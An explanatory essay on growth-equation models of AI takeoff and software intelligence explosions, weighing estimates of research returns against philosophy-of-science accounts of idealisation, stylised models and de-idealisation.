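# Idealised and Stylised Models of AI Takeoff and Recursive Self-Improvement

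## Takeoff, recursive self-improvement and growth equations

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability at AI research to far beyond it. Takeoff speed refers to how long that takes. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so forecasters use models, most of which rely on reasoning that is sixty years old. These models are often just a few equations relating the ability of current AI systems to the pace at which better ones appear.

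### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*).

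Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes out the loop in this argument. AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on, with each system better than the last at intellectual work and therefore better at building its successor. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines but declined to say how: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

But "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose AI₁ scores 100 on an ability scale, AI₂ 110, AI₃ 115 and AI₄ 117.5, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the scores stay below 120. Or suppose the gains don't shrink but each round takes ten years. The loop is then real, but nobody would call it an explosion. Good gave a good reason to expect a loop, but its speed depends on how much each round adds and how long each round takes, and his argument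 doesn't establish either.

### The vocabulary

Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about how much of it must run without people for the term to apply. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". Ord uses it much more broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all the work, where an AI builds an entirely new system instead of altering itself, or where the gains soon stop. The broad sense suits modelling better, since a model of takeoff has to cover the approach to full automation as well as what comes after it. From here on, recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more.

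People who debate takeoff speed often distinguish between hard and soft takeoffs. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) describes a hard takeoff as swift and radical, and a soft takeoff as slower and more incremental. These labels are useful, but they don't specify how long either kind of takeoff would take.

AI can speed up its own development through hardware, meaning more and better chips, or through software, meaning data, algorithms, code and the way a laboratory organises its research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on software because AI systems appear to be improving quickly at the research that produces software advances, and because a company can use an improved system in the next round of research almost at once, whereas new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. A software intelligence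 explosion is an acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software alone, with the stock of computing hardware held fixed.

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the computation, the effect is much like doubling the number of chips. Chan and colleagues work with an estimate that software progress doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. At that rate, a data centre's effective compute would grow about sixfold in a year without any new chips.

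A time horizon is a measure of what a system can do: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, fits a curve of the chance of success against the time a task takes a human. As Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, METR then reads off the length at which the model should succeed half the time, and a second, much shorter length at which it should succeed four times in five. Anthropic lists the progress of its own models on software tasks: about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic gives the recent doubling time as roughly four months and Chan and colleagues as about three. (The four-minute and twelve-hour figures on their own imply a little over three.)

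By late 2026 AI was already doing a measurable share of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside attempt to judge how much AI is speeding the company up. Takeoff models are also being used in the argument over pacing AI research. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, cite a takeoff calculation in a paper urging governments to develop ways to pace and constrain automated AI research.

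### One equation, three kinds of growth

That calculation, like many others in the field, rests on a single line:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is some measure of how capable AI is, and dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising at a given moment. The right-hand side makes that speed depend on the current level of A, which is how the equation represents Good's loop. The positive constant k scales the speed, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly the speed depends on the current level of A. Ord writes the exponent as r, but Chan and colleagues use r for a different quantity, so the exponent is always p here.

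Let A rise tenfold. If p is 1/2, improvement becomes about 3.2 times as fast, since 3.2 is roughly the square root of ten. If p is 1 it becomes ten times as fast, and if p is 2, a hundred times. The comparison that matters is between the speed and the size of the thing that is growing. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate, the figure people have in mind when they say that something grows by so many per cent a year:

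(1/A) dA/dt = kA^(p−1)

If p is below 1, this rate falls as A rises. If p equals 1, the rate stays at k and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate rises with A and growth is faster than exponential.

Each time A doubles, its proportional growth rate is multiplied by 2^(p−1), so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. In the table, k is set so that the first doubling takes twelve months.

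| p | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | 1 to 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | about 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | just under 2 years |

Growth in the top row never stops, and in absolute terms it keeps speeding up: A rises with the square of time. It is slower than exponential because each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. The middle row works like money at a fixed rate of compound interest. In the bottom row the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 24 months, since 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on adds up to 24. At that date the equation makes A infinite. Mathematicians call such a date a singularity, and under this equation every p above 1 produces one. Starting from a level A₀, it arrives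 at

t* = A₀^(1−p) / ((p−1)k)

Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects a real quantity to go to infinity. The usual view is that the equation stops matching the world before t*. An exponential curve can describe the early spread of a population very well but fail once the population runs out of room. Similarly, a curve with a singularity may fit AI progress for a period and then fail. Even if that period is short, capability could increase enormously during it.

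The exponent p determines how growth behaves in the long run, but growth over the next few years also depends on k, so "p above 1" does not necessarily mean "fast" and "p below 1" does not necessarily mean "slow". With p at 1.1 and a first doubling of twelve months, each doubling is only about 7% shorter than the last, and the singularity is about fifteen years away. With p at 1/2 and a first doubling of one month, A grows a thousandfold in a little over six years, compared with ten years in the exponential row of the table. Ord makes a related point about danger. If AI only ran the existing course of progress at ten times the speed, a decade of advances would arrive every year, with no change in the shape of the curve.

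Chan and colleagues estimate the equation's exponent at about 1.39, using historical data on three subfields of AI research and assuming that AI does all of the research. With that exponent, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, the proportional growth rate is more than ten times its starting value, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. If this continued without limit, the singularity would come at about 19 months. Chan and colleagues do not expect this to happen, because some problems can only be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

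### Parameters and structure

The numbers k and p are parameters, which the modeller has to set from data or judgement before the equation yields a forecast. The structure of the model is whatever stays the same when those numbers change. Here it includes using one quantity, A, to represent everything AI can do, and assuming that the speed of progress depends only on A. It also includes the model's functional form, which is the choice of a power of A, rather than another type of expression, to relate the speed of progress to A.

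Better data may correct a wrong value of p, but an error in the equation's structure is harder to catch because no setting of the parameters will reveal it. For example, no choice of k and p reproduces the earlier series of machines that scored 100, 110, 115 and 117.5 and never got past 120. As long as k is positive, the growth rate kA^p is also positive, and A eventually passes any given level. Even a negative exponent, under which each advance makes the next one slower, only delays this. Ord observes that diminishing returns in the standard power-law models can never halt progress, and calls this a by-product of the functional form. Finding no ceiling at any value of p is therefore no evidence about whether AI has one.

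To get a ceiling, one has to change the equation. The textbook way is to add a term that is tiny at first and grows:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Growth now levels off as A approaches K. When A is a hundredth of K, the new term slows growth by only 1%, so it would be hard to distinguish this curve from a plain exponential using rough measurements from that period. When A reaches half of K, the term halves the growth rate. Two models can therefore fit nearly all the existing evidence equally well and still give completely different forecasts.

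Besides the ceiling, the equation omits most of what goes on in an AI laboratory, though the exponent p can account for some things, such as the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Chan and colleagues list limits on computing power and data, research tasks that machines may struggle to take over, and training runs that can last three months or more, but their calculation includes none of these. It also leaves out investors, regulators and rival companies. Chan and colleagues omit the limits on computing power and data deliberately, "for simplicity", and still take the result as a reason for governments to prepare.

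## What idealised, isolating and stylised models are

Physicists leave out friction for much the same reason that Chan and colleagues leave out limits on computing power: the calculation gets easier and one influence is easier to see. Take a block sliding down a plane tilted at angle θ. If the plane has no friction, the block gains speed at the rate

a = g sin θ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At a tilt of 30 degrees that gives 4.9. If the surfaces grip each other, the rate becomes

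a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

where the coefficient μ measures the strength of the grip. With μ at 0.02 the answer is 4.7, so the frictionless formula was nearly right. With μ at 0.3 the answer is 2.4, less than half. With μ at 0.6 a block at rest stays where it is. The frictionless formula looks the same in all these cases, and one has to know something about the plane to tell whether to trust it.

### Omission, distortion and isolation

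The formula leaves out the colour of the block as well as friction. *Models and Theories* (Frigg 2023) calls the missing colour an abstraction and the missing friction an idealisation. An abstraction drops a kind of property that the model does not deal with at all. The model contains nothing about colour, so it implies nothing false about it. Leaving out friction is a distortion because the model does deal with forces, and without friction it gives the wrong total force on the block.

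Whether an omission distorts a model depends on how the world works. Frigg notes that climate modellers left out vegetation until the late 1990s. This was an idealisation, because plants change the amount of carbon in the air, which changes temperature. If plants had no effect on anything else in the models, leaving them out would have been a harmless abstraction. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, uses "idealisation" more narrowly, for falsehoods that a modeller knows about and adopts for a purpose, typically by setting some quantity to an extreme such as zero or infinity. On that usage, leaving out vegetation was an idealisation only if the modellers knew what plants did, and otherwise it was a mistake. The narrower usage has the advantage of covering only deliberate distortions, which a modeller can give reasons for.

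Approximation is different again. Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, sets out an example from the philosopher John Norton, in which a body of unit mass falls from rest through air that resists it slightly. If c is the strength of the resistance, the speed v at time t follows

dv/dt = g − cv, so v = (g/c)(1 − e^(−ct))

While ct is small, the body's speed is close to v = gt. We can treat this formula as an approximation, an inexact description of the real body that we get by expanding the exact solution as a series and dropping the small terms. We can also treat it as an exact description of an idealisation, an imagined body falling in a vacuum that stands in for the real one. The formula and its errors are the same either way. With c at 0.1 per second, gt is 5% too high after one second. After twenty seconds it is more than twice the true speed, because air resistance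 keeps the real body below 98 metres per second however long it falls.

Idealisations can isolate a factor. Mäki compares them to the controls in a laboratory experiment, since a modeller who sets friction and air resistance to zero can study what gravity does alone. An experimenter can partly isolate gravity without any false assumption, by polishing the plane. The philosopher Ernan McMullin (1985), in *Galilean Idealization*, counts this as idealisation too, but of a "causal" kind, in which the experimenter simplifies the world itself. Some idealisations, however, isolate nothing. Physicists often treat a gas as having infinitely many molecules, and Frigg points out that it makes little sense to describe this as shutting out a factor called finiteness.

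Mäki's main example of isolation is J. H. von Thünen's 1826 economic model of a single town on a flat, uniformly fertile plain, cut off from the rest of the world. Land near the town costs more, and goods from further away cost more to transport. Farmers who weigh these costs against each other form rings around the town, each ring with its own use of the land. Thünen knew no such place existed. He wanted to study a factor "whose operation we see but dimly in reality", where many other factors act at the same time.

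### Stylised models, toy models and stylised facts

Thünen's plain is also a stylised model, meaning a small model that keeps only a few broad features of its subject. Toy models are the extreme case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes them as extremely simplified and strongly distorted, often with only a few causes, and usually poor at prediction. In a related example, the economist George Akerlof explained the price gap between new and used cars solely by sellers knowing more than buyers about the cars they sell. Stylised and toy models differ only in degree, so a critic who calls a model a toy still has to say what it lacks for its purpose.

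A stylised fact is a broad regularity that modellers accept as roughly true while ignoring the exceptions. It differs from a datum, which is a single recorded observation, such as one AI system's failure at one task. Researchers rarely test theories against raw data. They remove faulty observations and fit a smooth curve to the rest, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result a model of data. METR's time horizons are an example, since METR reads each one off a fitted curve. "Time horizons double every few months" is a stylised fact based on these. A model that reproduces it has matched a summary that somebody chose, and the data alone do not determine which curve to fit.

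### Three justifications for distorting

The philosopher Michael Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, sorts idealisations by the reason for making them. Modellers use Galilean idealisation, named after Galileo's practice of setting aside friction and air resistance, when the full problem is too hard. They solve an easier problem and put the missing factors back as mathematics and computers improve, so the distortion is temporary, at least in principle.

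De-idealisation, which means replacing a simplifying assumption with a more realistic one, may not bring a model's answer closer to the truth when several omitted factors have opposing effects. Frigg treats such improvement as a condition that some cases meet and others don't. Suppose friction takes 0.5 off the block's acceleration and a tailwind adds 0.5. The model with neither gives the right answer by luck, and adding friction alone makes the model more realistic but its answer worse.

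Minimalist idealisation leaves factors out in order to explain, with no intention of restoring them later. Frigg illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Michael Strevens. The gravity of Mars slightly altered the path of the bullets that killed Rasputin, but he would have died anyway. Including Mars would make the account of his death more complete, but it wouldn't explain the death any better. Strevens goes further and holds that irrelevant detail makes an explanation worse.

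In multiple-models idealisation, researchers keep several models, each distorted in its own way. They do not look for a single best model because none would serve all their aims.

The same equation can fall under any of these headings, but the modeller's obligations differ. Someone who offers a Galilean justification should later provide a fuller version, or at least some idea of what it would show. A minimalist must show that the missing factors make no difference to the thing explained, which is much harder than pointing out that the calculation was difficult. Chan and colleagues' appeal to simplicity is a Galilean justification, so it is fair to ask what happens to their result when the limits on computing power and data are restored.

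### What an idealising assumption asserts

"The plane has no friction" is false if taken literally. Mäki argues that modellers who write it usually mean something else, which may well be true. His own example is a closed economy, with no imports or exports, but his four readings apply equally well to the plane.

| Reading | What the modeller means | How it could turn out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | Friction is too small to matter for this use | The real block is much slower than the formula predicts |
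| Applicability | The formula is for planes with little or no friction | The plane in question turns out to be rough |
| Tractability | Leaving friction out makes the mathematics manageable | The fuller equation is just as easy to solve |
| Early step | A later version will include friction | Nobody ever builds the later version |

These readings of the frictionless model give very different amounts of support for its answer. If friction is negligible, or the plane is one to which the formula applies, there is some reason to trust the answer. If friction is left out only to make the mathematics manageable, there is no such reason, because an easy equation can be badly wrong. If the model is an early step towards a more realistic one, the support has to come from the later work. The readings also have to be checked case by case. Galileo's law of falling bodies, which assumes a vacuum, works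 well for a cannonball dropped through air and badly for a feather.

Mäki uses the same law to expose a common mistake. In an essay of 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that if physicists may assume a vacuum, economists may assume that firms maximise profit. Mäki replies that the comparison matches up the wrong parts. The vacuum shuts out the air, and its counterpart in economics is the assumption that firms have no other motives. Profit maximisation is the counterpart of gravity, the force under study. The success of frictionless planes in physics may lend some support to leaving things out, but it lends none to the mechanism that a modeller leaves in. (The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that economic models isolate mechanisms in the way physics experiments do.)

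### Levins and the limits on having everything

Including everything in a model to avoid these problems would create others. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the biologist Richard Levins (1966) suggested that such a model of interacting species might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some taking a lifetime each. He thought that even good computers could not solve the equations, and that if they could, nobody would understand the solution. Biologists would like their models to be general, realistic and precise, but Levins held that they cannot maximise all three at once.

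Levins saw his colleagues giving up different things in their models. Many fishery biologists gave up generality, and made accurate, testable predictions about particular populations over short periods. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. They wrote general equations with exact solutions, and hoped that what they left out would matter as little as friction often does. Levins and Robert MacArthur gave up precision. They assumed only whether a curve rises or falls, or which way it bends, and predicted only the direction of a difference, for example between tropical and temperate species. Because even these models contain artificial assumptions, Levins compared several with different assumptions and put most trust in the results they shared, a practice now known as robustness analysis.

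Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that the trade-off is not necessary. They sharpened the terms, calling one model more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it accounts for more of the independent variables known to have an effect. By these definitions, adding a variable can sometimes improve a model in every respect at once.

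Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that he had written about maximising a model's virtues, not increasing them. A poor model can improve on every count. Once a model is close to the best that anyone can build, gaining more of one virtue means losing some of another, unless a single available model is best on every count, and he thought it was up to his critics to show that this is true in biology. The reply works, but the claim it defends is modest, and Levins said it had seemed to him "obvious to the point of triviality". It does not show that any particular addition to a model makes the model worse in another respect. Later philosophers have mostly built on the practical side of his argument. Weisberg (2006), in *Forty years of 'the strategy'*, reads it as a defence of using several idealised models together, and *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific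 Model Building* treats a related trade-off as something to settle by context, with no strict theoretical limit.

In the more useful part of his reply, Levins denied that realism can be measured by counting variables, because adding variables can make a model less realistic. "Plants need nutrients" is general and true. Replacing "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium adds detail but misrepresents what plants need, because it leaves out nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium.

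A model's realism also depends on where one applies it. No population grows exponentially forever, but a bacterial culture does for one phase, and bacteriologists use the exponential equation within that phase to tell species apart. They give up generality for realism and precision.

### Adequacy for purpose

If a model's realism depends on the question, it makes little sense to ask whether the model is good in general. The philosopher Wendy Parker proposes judging a model by its adequacy for purpose, meaning whether it serves a stated use for particular users in particular circumstances, rather than by its overall likeness to the world. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) gives the example of a stick figure, which is close enough to a person for studying how arms and legs swing in walking but useless for studying facial expressions.

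One purpose of these models is to explain. Thünen's rings explain part of the pattern of land use around a real city, because land prices and transport costs affect land use there too. The rings can also serve as a benchmark to compare with the real map. As Mäki observes, the explanation then comes from what the model left out, such as rivers, mountains and other towns, which account for the differences.

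Showing that something is possible requires much less of a model. The economist Thomas Schelling built a model city in which residents move house according to mild preferences about their neighbours' skin colour. The city ends up segregated, although no resident wanted that. The model undermines the inference that a segregated city must be full of people who want segregation, though it does not establish that any real city became segregated this way. Mäki points out that this result is relevant to housing policy even without a forecast.

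A model can also set a bound. Friction can only slow a sliding block, so in still air the frictionless formula gives a speed that the real block cannot exceed. This bound is useful even when it is far from the true speed, but relying on it requires knowing whether each important omission raises or lowers the result. With a tailwind, for example, the block could move faster than the formula predicts.

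Forecasting requires the sizes of the omitted effects as well as their directions, and how much those effects matter depends heavily on how far ahead one looks. A frictionless model predicts that a block pushed along a level surface at two metres per second will slide at that speed forever. With a friction coefficient μ of 0.02, the block loses about a tenth of its speed in the first second and stops after about ten seconds. Less friction would let it slide further, but it would slide forever only if friction were exactly zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses such cases as singular limits, where the idealised system behaves differently in kind from systems arbitrarily close to it. A forecaster can safely use the frictionless model for the first half second, but not to predict whether the block ever stops.

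Comparing actions can be easier than forecasting, because a ranking may be right even when the numbers behind it are wrong. Leaving out a factor often doesn't change the ranking if that factor affects both options alike. For example, if two warehouse ramps have the same surface, parcels that slide will accelerate faster down the steeper one, however much friction there is. But the ranking can reverse if the omitted factor affects the options differently. If one ramp is at 30 degrees with a friction coefficient of 0.3, and the other is at 20 degrees with a coefficient of 0.02, the frictionless formula gives accelerations of 4.9 m/s² for the steeper ramp and 3.4 m/s² for the shallower one. Including friction changes these to 2.4 and 3.2 m/s², so parcels actually accelerate faster down the shallower ramp.

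### Whether idealisations can be removed

McMullin thought that scientists justify an idealised model by gradually adding back what they left out. Several philosophers object that science doesn't work this way. As Luo and Chua report, Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan argue that scientists do not start with a full description of the world and strip it down, so there is no process to reverse. Angela Potochnik argues that some idealisations are permanent, and that scientists put little effort into removing them or controlling their influence. Collin Rice holds that the distortions in a model can be so entangled that nobody can remove them one at a time. The liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus, which Frigg mentions, fits these objections. Physicists did not arrive at it by taking factors away from a real nucleus, and they cannot improve it by putting factors back.

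Luo and Chua accept that nobody ever reaches a complete description. They argue that we can still trust a model somewhat if it is close to a more realistic description, even if that description is itself idealised. They describe several ways of showing that a model in physics meets this condition.

De-idealisation within a model varies a quantity that the simple version had fixed. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas on the assumption that molecules take up no space and do not attract each other. The van der Waals equation drops both assumptions:

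(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a represents the attraction between molecules and b the space they occupy. As a and b shrink to zero, the equation reduces to the ideal gas law, and physicists can work out that the simpler law is reliable at low pressure and high temperature. The van der Waals equation is an improvement but still incomplete, because it treats molecules as hard spheres.

When no such quantity is available, support can come from de-idealisation between models, which means finding the same feature in a more realistic family of models. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that the singularities inside them, where the theory breaks down, came from that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later used different mathematics to show that singularities arise under much more general conditions, without the symmetry. Luo and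 Chua extend this method to models of different subjects, such as gravitational and electromagnetic waves, but only where the likeness is physical as well as mathematical.

De-idealisation by measurement means comparing successive versions of a model with observations to see whether the gaps shrink. Newton's theory of gravity at first gave only half the observed rate for a slow rotation of the moon's orbit, and some astronomers began to doubt it. Alexis Clairaut then carried the same calculation one step further, and most of the gap disappeared. A model can also fail this test. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom matched a measured constant of hydrogen to three figures, but later refinements could not remove its disagreements with new experiments, and physicists abandoned it.

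Measurement is sometimes less decisive than this. Luo and Chua also cite the Ising model, a very simple model of magnets that physicists came to use for fluids as well. In the 1960s it gave about 5.2 for a quantity that experiments put at about 4.2, while older theories gave 3. The Ising model was off by 1.0 and the older theories by 1.2, which alone would be a weak reason to prefer it. The stronger reason was that its agreement with experiments improved as physicists refined both the model and the experiments.

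Luo and Chua acknowledge that a stricter reader might count only comparisons between models of the same subject as de-idealisation, and regard the rest as other ways of justifying a model. Under either classification, the methods require different evidence. Comparing two models requires only the models and some reason to think one is more realistic, but it will not reveal a mistake they share. Measurement can reveal such a mistake, but only for things that have already happened, which for takeoff models means the years leading up to a takeoff.

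## Isolating the software research feedback loop

Forecasters can use data from before a takeoff to estimate the parameters of a takeoff model, but they must first choose its equation. Most choose one that isolates a single feedback loop, in which better software leads to more research and more research leads to better software. They hold hardware fixed and leave out nearly everything else, much as Thünen left rivers and mountains out of his model of agricultural land use.

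### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an informal version of the loop in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, states it as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When people supply all the effort, optimisation power depends on how many of them work on the problem. Once the system does most of the work on itself, optimisation power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, the system's intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and the system gains the same amount of intelligence every year.

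One participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion found Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff weak. Bostrom expected low recalcitrance mainly because an AI could suddenly exploit existing stocks of hardware and content. The participant replied that developers had probably used these up already, and that each could give only a single boost anyway. That leaves the argument depending entirely on a huge increase in optimisation power. A more basic problem is that neither optimisation power nor recalcitrance has a unit, so any takeoff speed could be attributed afterwards to the level of recalcitrance.

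### The idea-production equation

In the 1990s the economist Charles Jones wrote down an equation for how research produces ideas across a whole economy. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is software quality and E is effective research labour, the amount of research work done at a given moment. The equation is a version of Bostrom's ratio that one can fit to data, with E^λ as optimisation power and A^(β−1) as recalcitrance.

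The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort, since two teams working at the same time may make the same discovery. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see in the proportional growth rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

If β is positive, a team of fixed size improves software quality by smaller and smaller percentages, because researchers find the easy improvements first. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles.

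To keep software improving at a steady percentage rate, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research labour then produces r = λ/β doublings of software quality, where r is the returns to software research. If r is 2, software quality doubles twice for every doubling of research labour. Economists call such growth semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces it, but it lasts only while the research workforce keeps growing. In Jones's model, population growth supplies the extra researchers.

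### Replacing the researchers

If AI does all the research, the workforce no longer depends on population, and the modeller has to specify how it depends on software.

Chan and colleagues consider two cases. In one, better software makes AI systems cheaper to run. If an improvement halves the computing power that one AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many, so research labour is proportional to software quality: E = kA. In the other, better software makes the systems more capable and not more numerous. E = kA still holds if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in capability, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable". Substituting kA for E gives

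dA/dt = k^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p again, with a different constant and p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when p is above 1, meaning λ is greater than β, or equivalently r is above 1. If doubling the research workforce more than doubles software quality, the resulting larger workforce more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

The same threshold appears in a toy model from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double efficiency, so after two months the chips run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write the six papers, and four researchers need four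 and a half months to write the eighteen, so progress slows. If instead each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. The threshold is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. The value of r is about 0.6 in the case that slows and 1.7 in the case that accelerates.

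### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before full automation. If software quality and research labour have both been growing at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by that of research labour. Forethought gives a very rough example for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithms, applied to large datasets, became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That would make r about 4, though Eth and Davidson tell readers to take this figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

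They put more weight on work by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch's median estimate of r for the efficiency of training image-recognition systems was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates elsewhere were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing systems, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle.

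Forethought then adjusts for what these figures leave out. Fine-tuning and better tools multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that efficiency measures don't capture might double it again. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. But all the historical progress happened while computing power was growing rapidly, and some of it may have depended on that growth. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. They support each adjustment with arguments rather than measurements, and halving an estimate of 1.4 is enough to change the predicted outcome from accelerating progress to slowing progress.

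*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research labour. Its central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold, but the intervals for the other two fields extend down to 0.73 and 0.38.

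Ho and Whitfill regard the data as flawed. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind most language models, works partly because of a technique from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for software quality, not a year-by-year record, so they had to assume steady progress.

They describe a second method, which uses OpenAI's computing power and staff between 2022 and 2025 instead of papers. In continuously compounded annual rates, computing power grew by about 1.3, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. Ho and Whitfill give computing power two-thirds of the weight, so research inputs grew by about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method ignores outside research that OpenAI drew on. Counting it would probably mean slower growth in inputs,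 and so a higher r.

Chan and colleagues convert the three estimates based on papers into a timetable. Averaging across the fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which produce the exponent p of 1.39 and the tenfold acceleration within about 17 months. They also explain why the true r might be different. Some improvements work well only in very large training runs, so past growth in computing power may account for some of the progress credited to software. In the other direction, most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run. Existing estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers depends most directly on how efficiently they can run one.

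The value of 1.40 for λ is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas λ was included to account for researchers getting in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They explain that there is too little data to estimate λ and β separately, but they hope that the ratio is more reliable.

That hope is enough for the threshold, which depends only on the ratio. The timetable depends on the difference λ − β, which can change a great deal while the ratio stays the same. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.505, r is still 1.39, but the tenfold acceleration takes 32 months instead of 17. Forethought's projections ignore duplicated effort, which amounts to setting λ at 1, and with that value and the same r it takes 23 months. Accepting the estimate of r therefore gives little reason to accept the 17-month figure.

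### How much the threshold matters

When AI does all the research, each doubling of software quality takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months. If λ − β is 0.1, each doubling is 7% shorter than the last, and a thousandfold gain, which is ten doublings, takes about 34 months. If λ − β is zero, the same gain takes 45 months. If λ − β is −0.1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the gain takes 63 months.

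| λ − β | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | 10^16-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 18 months | 19 months | 19 months |
| 0.1 | 34 months | 50 months | 5.5 years |
| 0 | 45 months | 7.5 years | 20 years |
| −0.1 | 63 months | 16 years | about 200 years |

The lower three rows span the threshold, but their values in the first column differ by less than a factor of two. After only five doublings they would be hard to tell apart, at 20, 22 and 26 months. The curves separate later, since infinitely many doublings take 67 months in total when λ − β is 0.1 but cannot be completed in any finite time when it is −0.1.

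How much the threshold matters therefore depends on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software can improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten after full automation, which covers the last two columns of the table. At the lower end, crossing the threshold from −0.1 to 0.1 saves about eleven years, and at the upper end it saves about two centuries. But these figures assume that λ and β stay constant. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall to zero as software approaches its limits, so a takeoff could start above the threshold and finish below it.

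How quickly software improves over a finite range also depends on the starting speed. In one of Forethought's examples, r is only 0.7, but the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year.

### The argument from isolation

The equation describes an imaginary world in which AI does all the research and λ and β are constant. Getting from there to a conclusion about real AI progress takes an argument with three premises:

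1. The mechanism exists. AI systems do AI research, and better software gives them more research labour.
2. The mechanism works outside the model as it does inside.
3. Nothing that the modeller left out cancels it.

If all three hold and r is above 1, AI progress will accelerate once AI does all the research.

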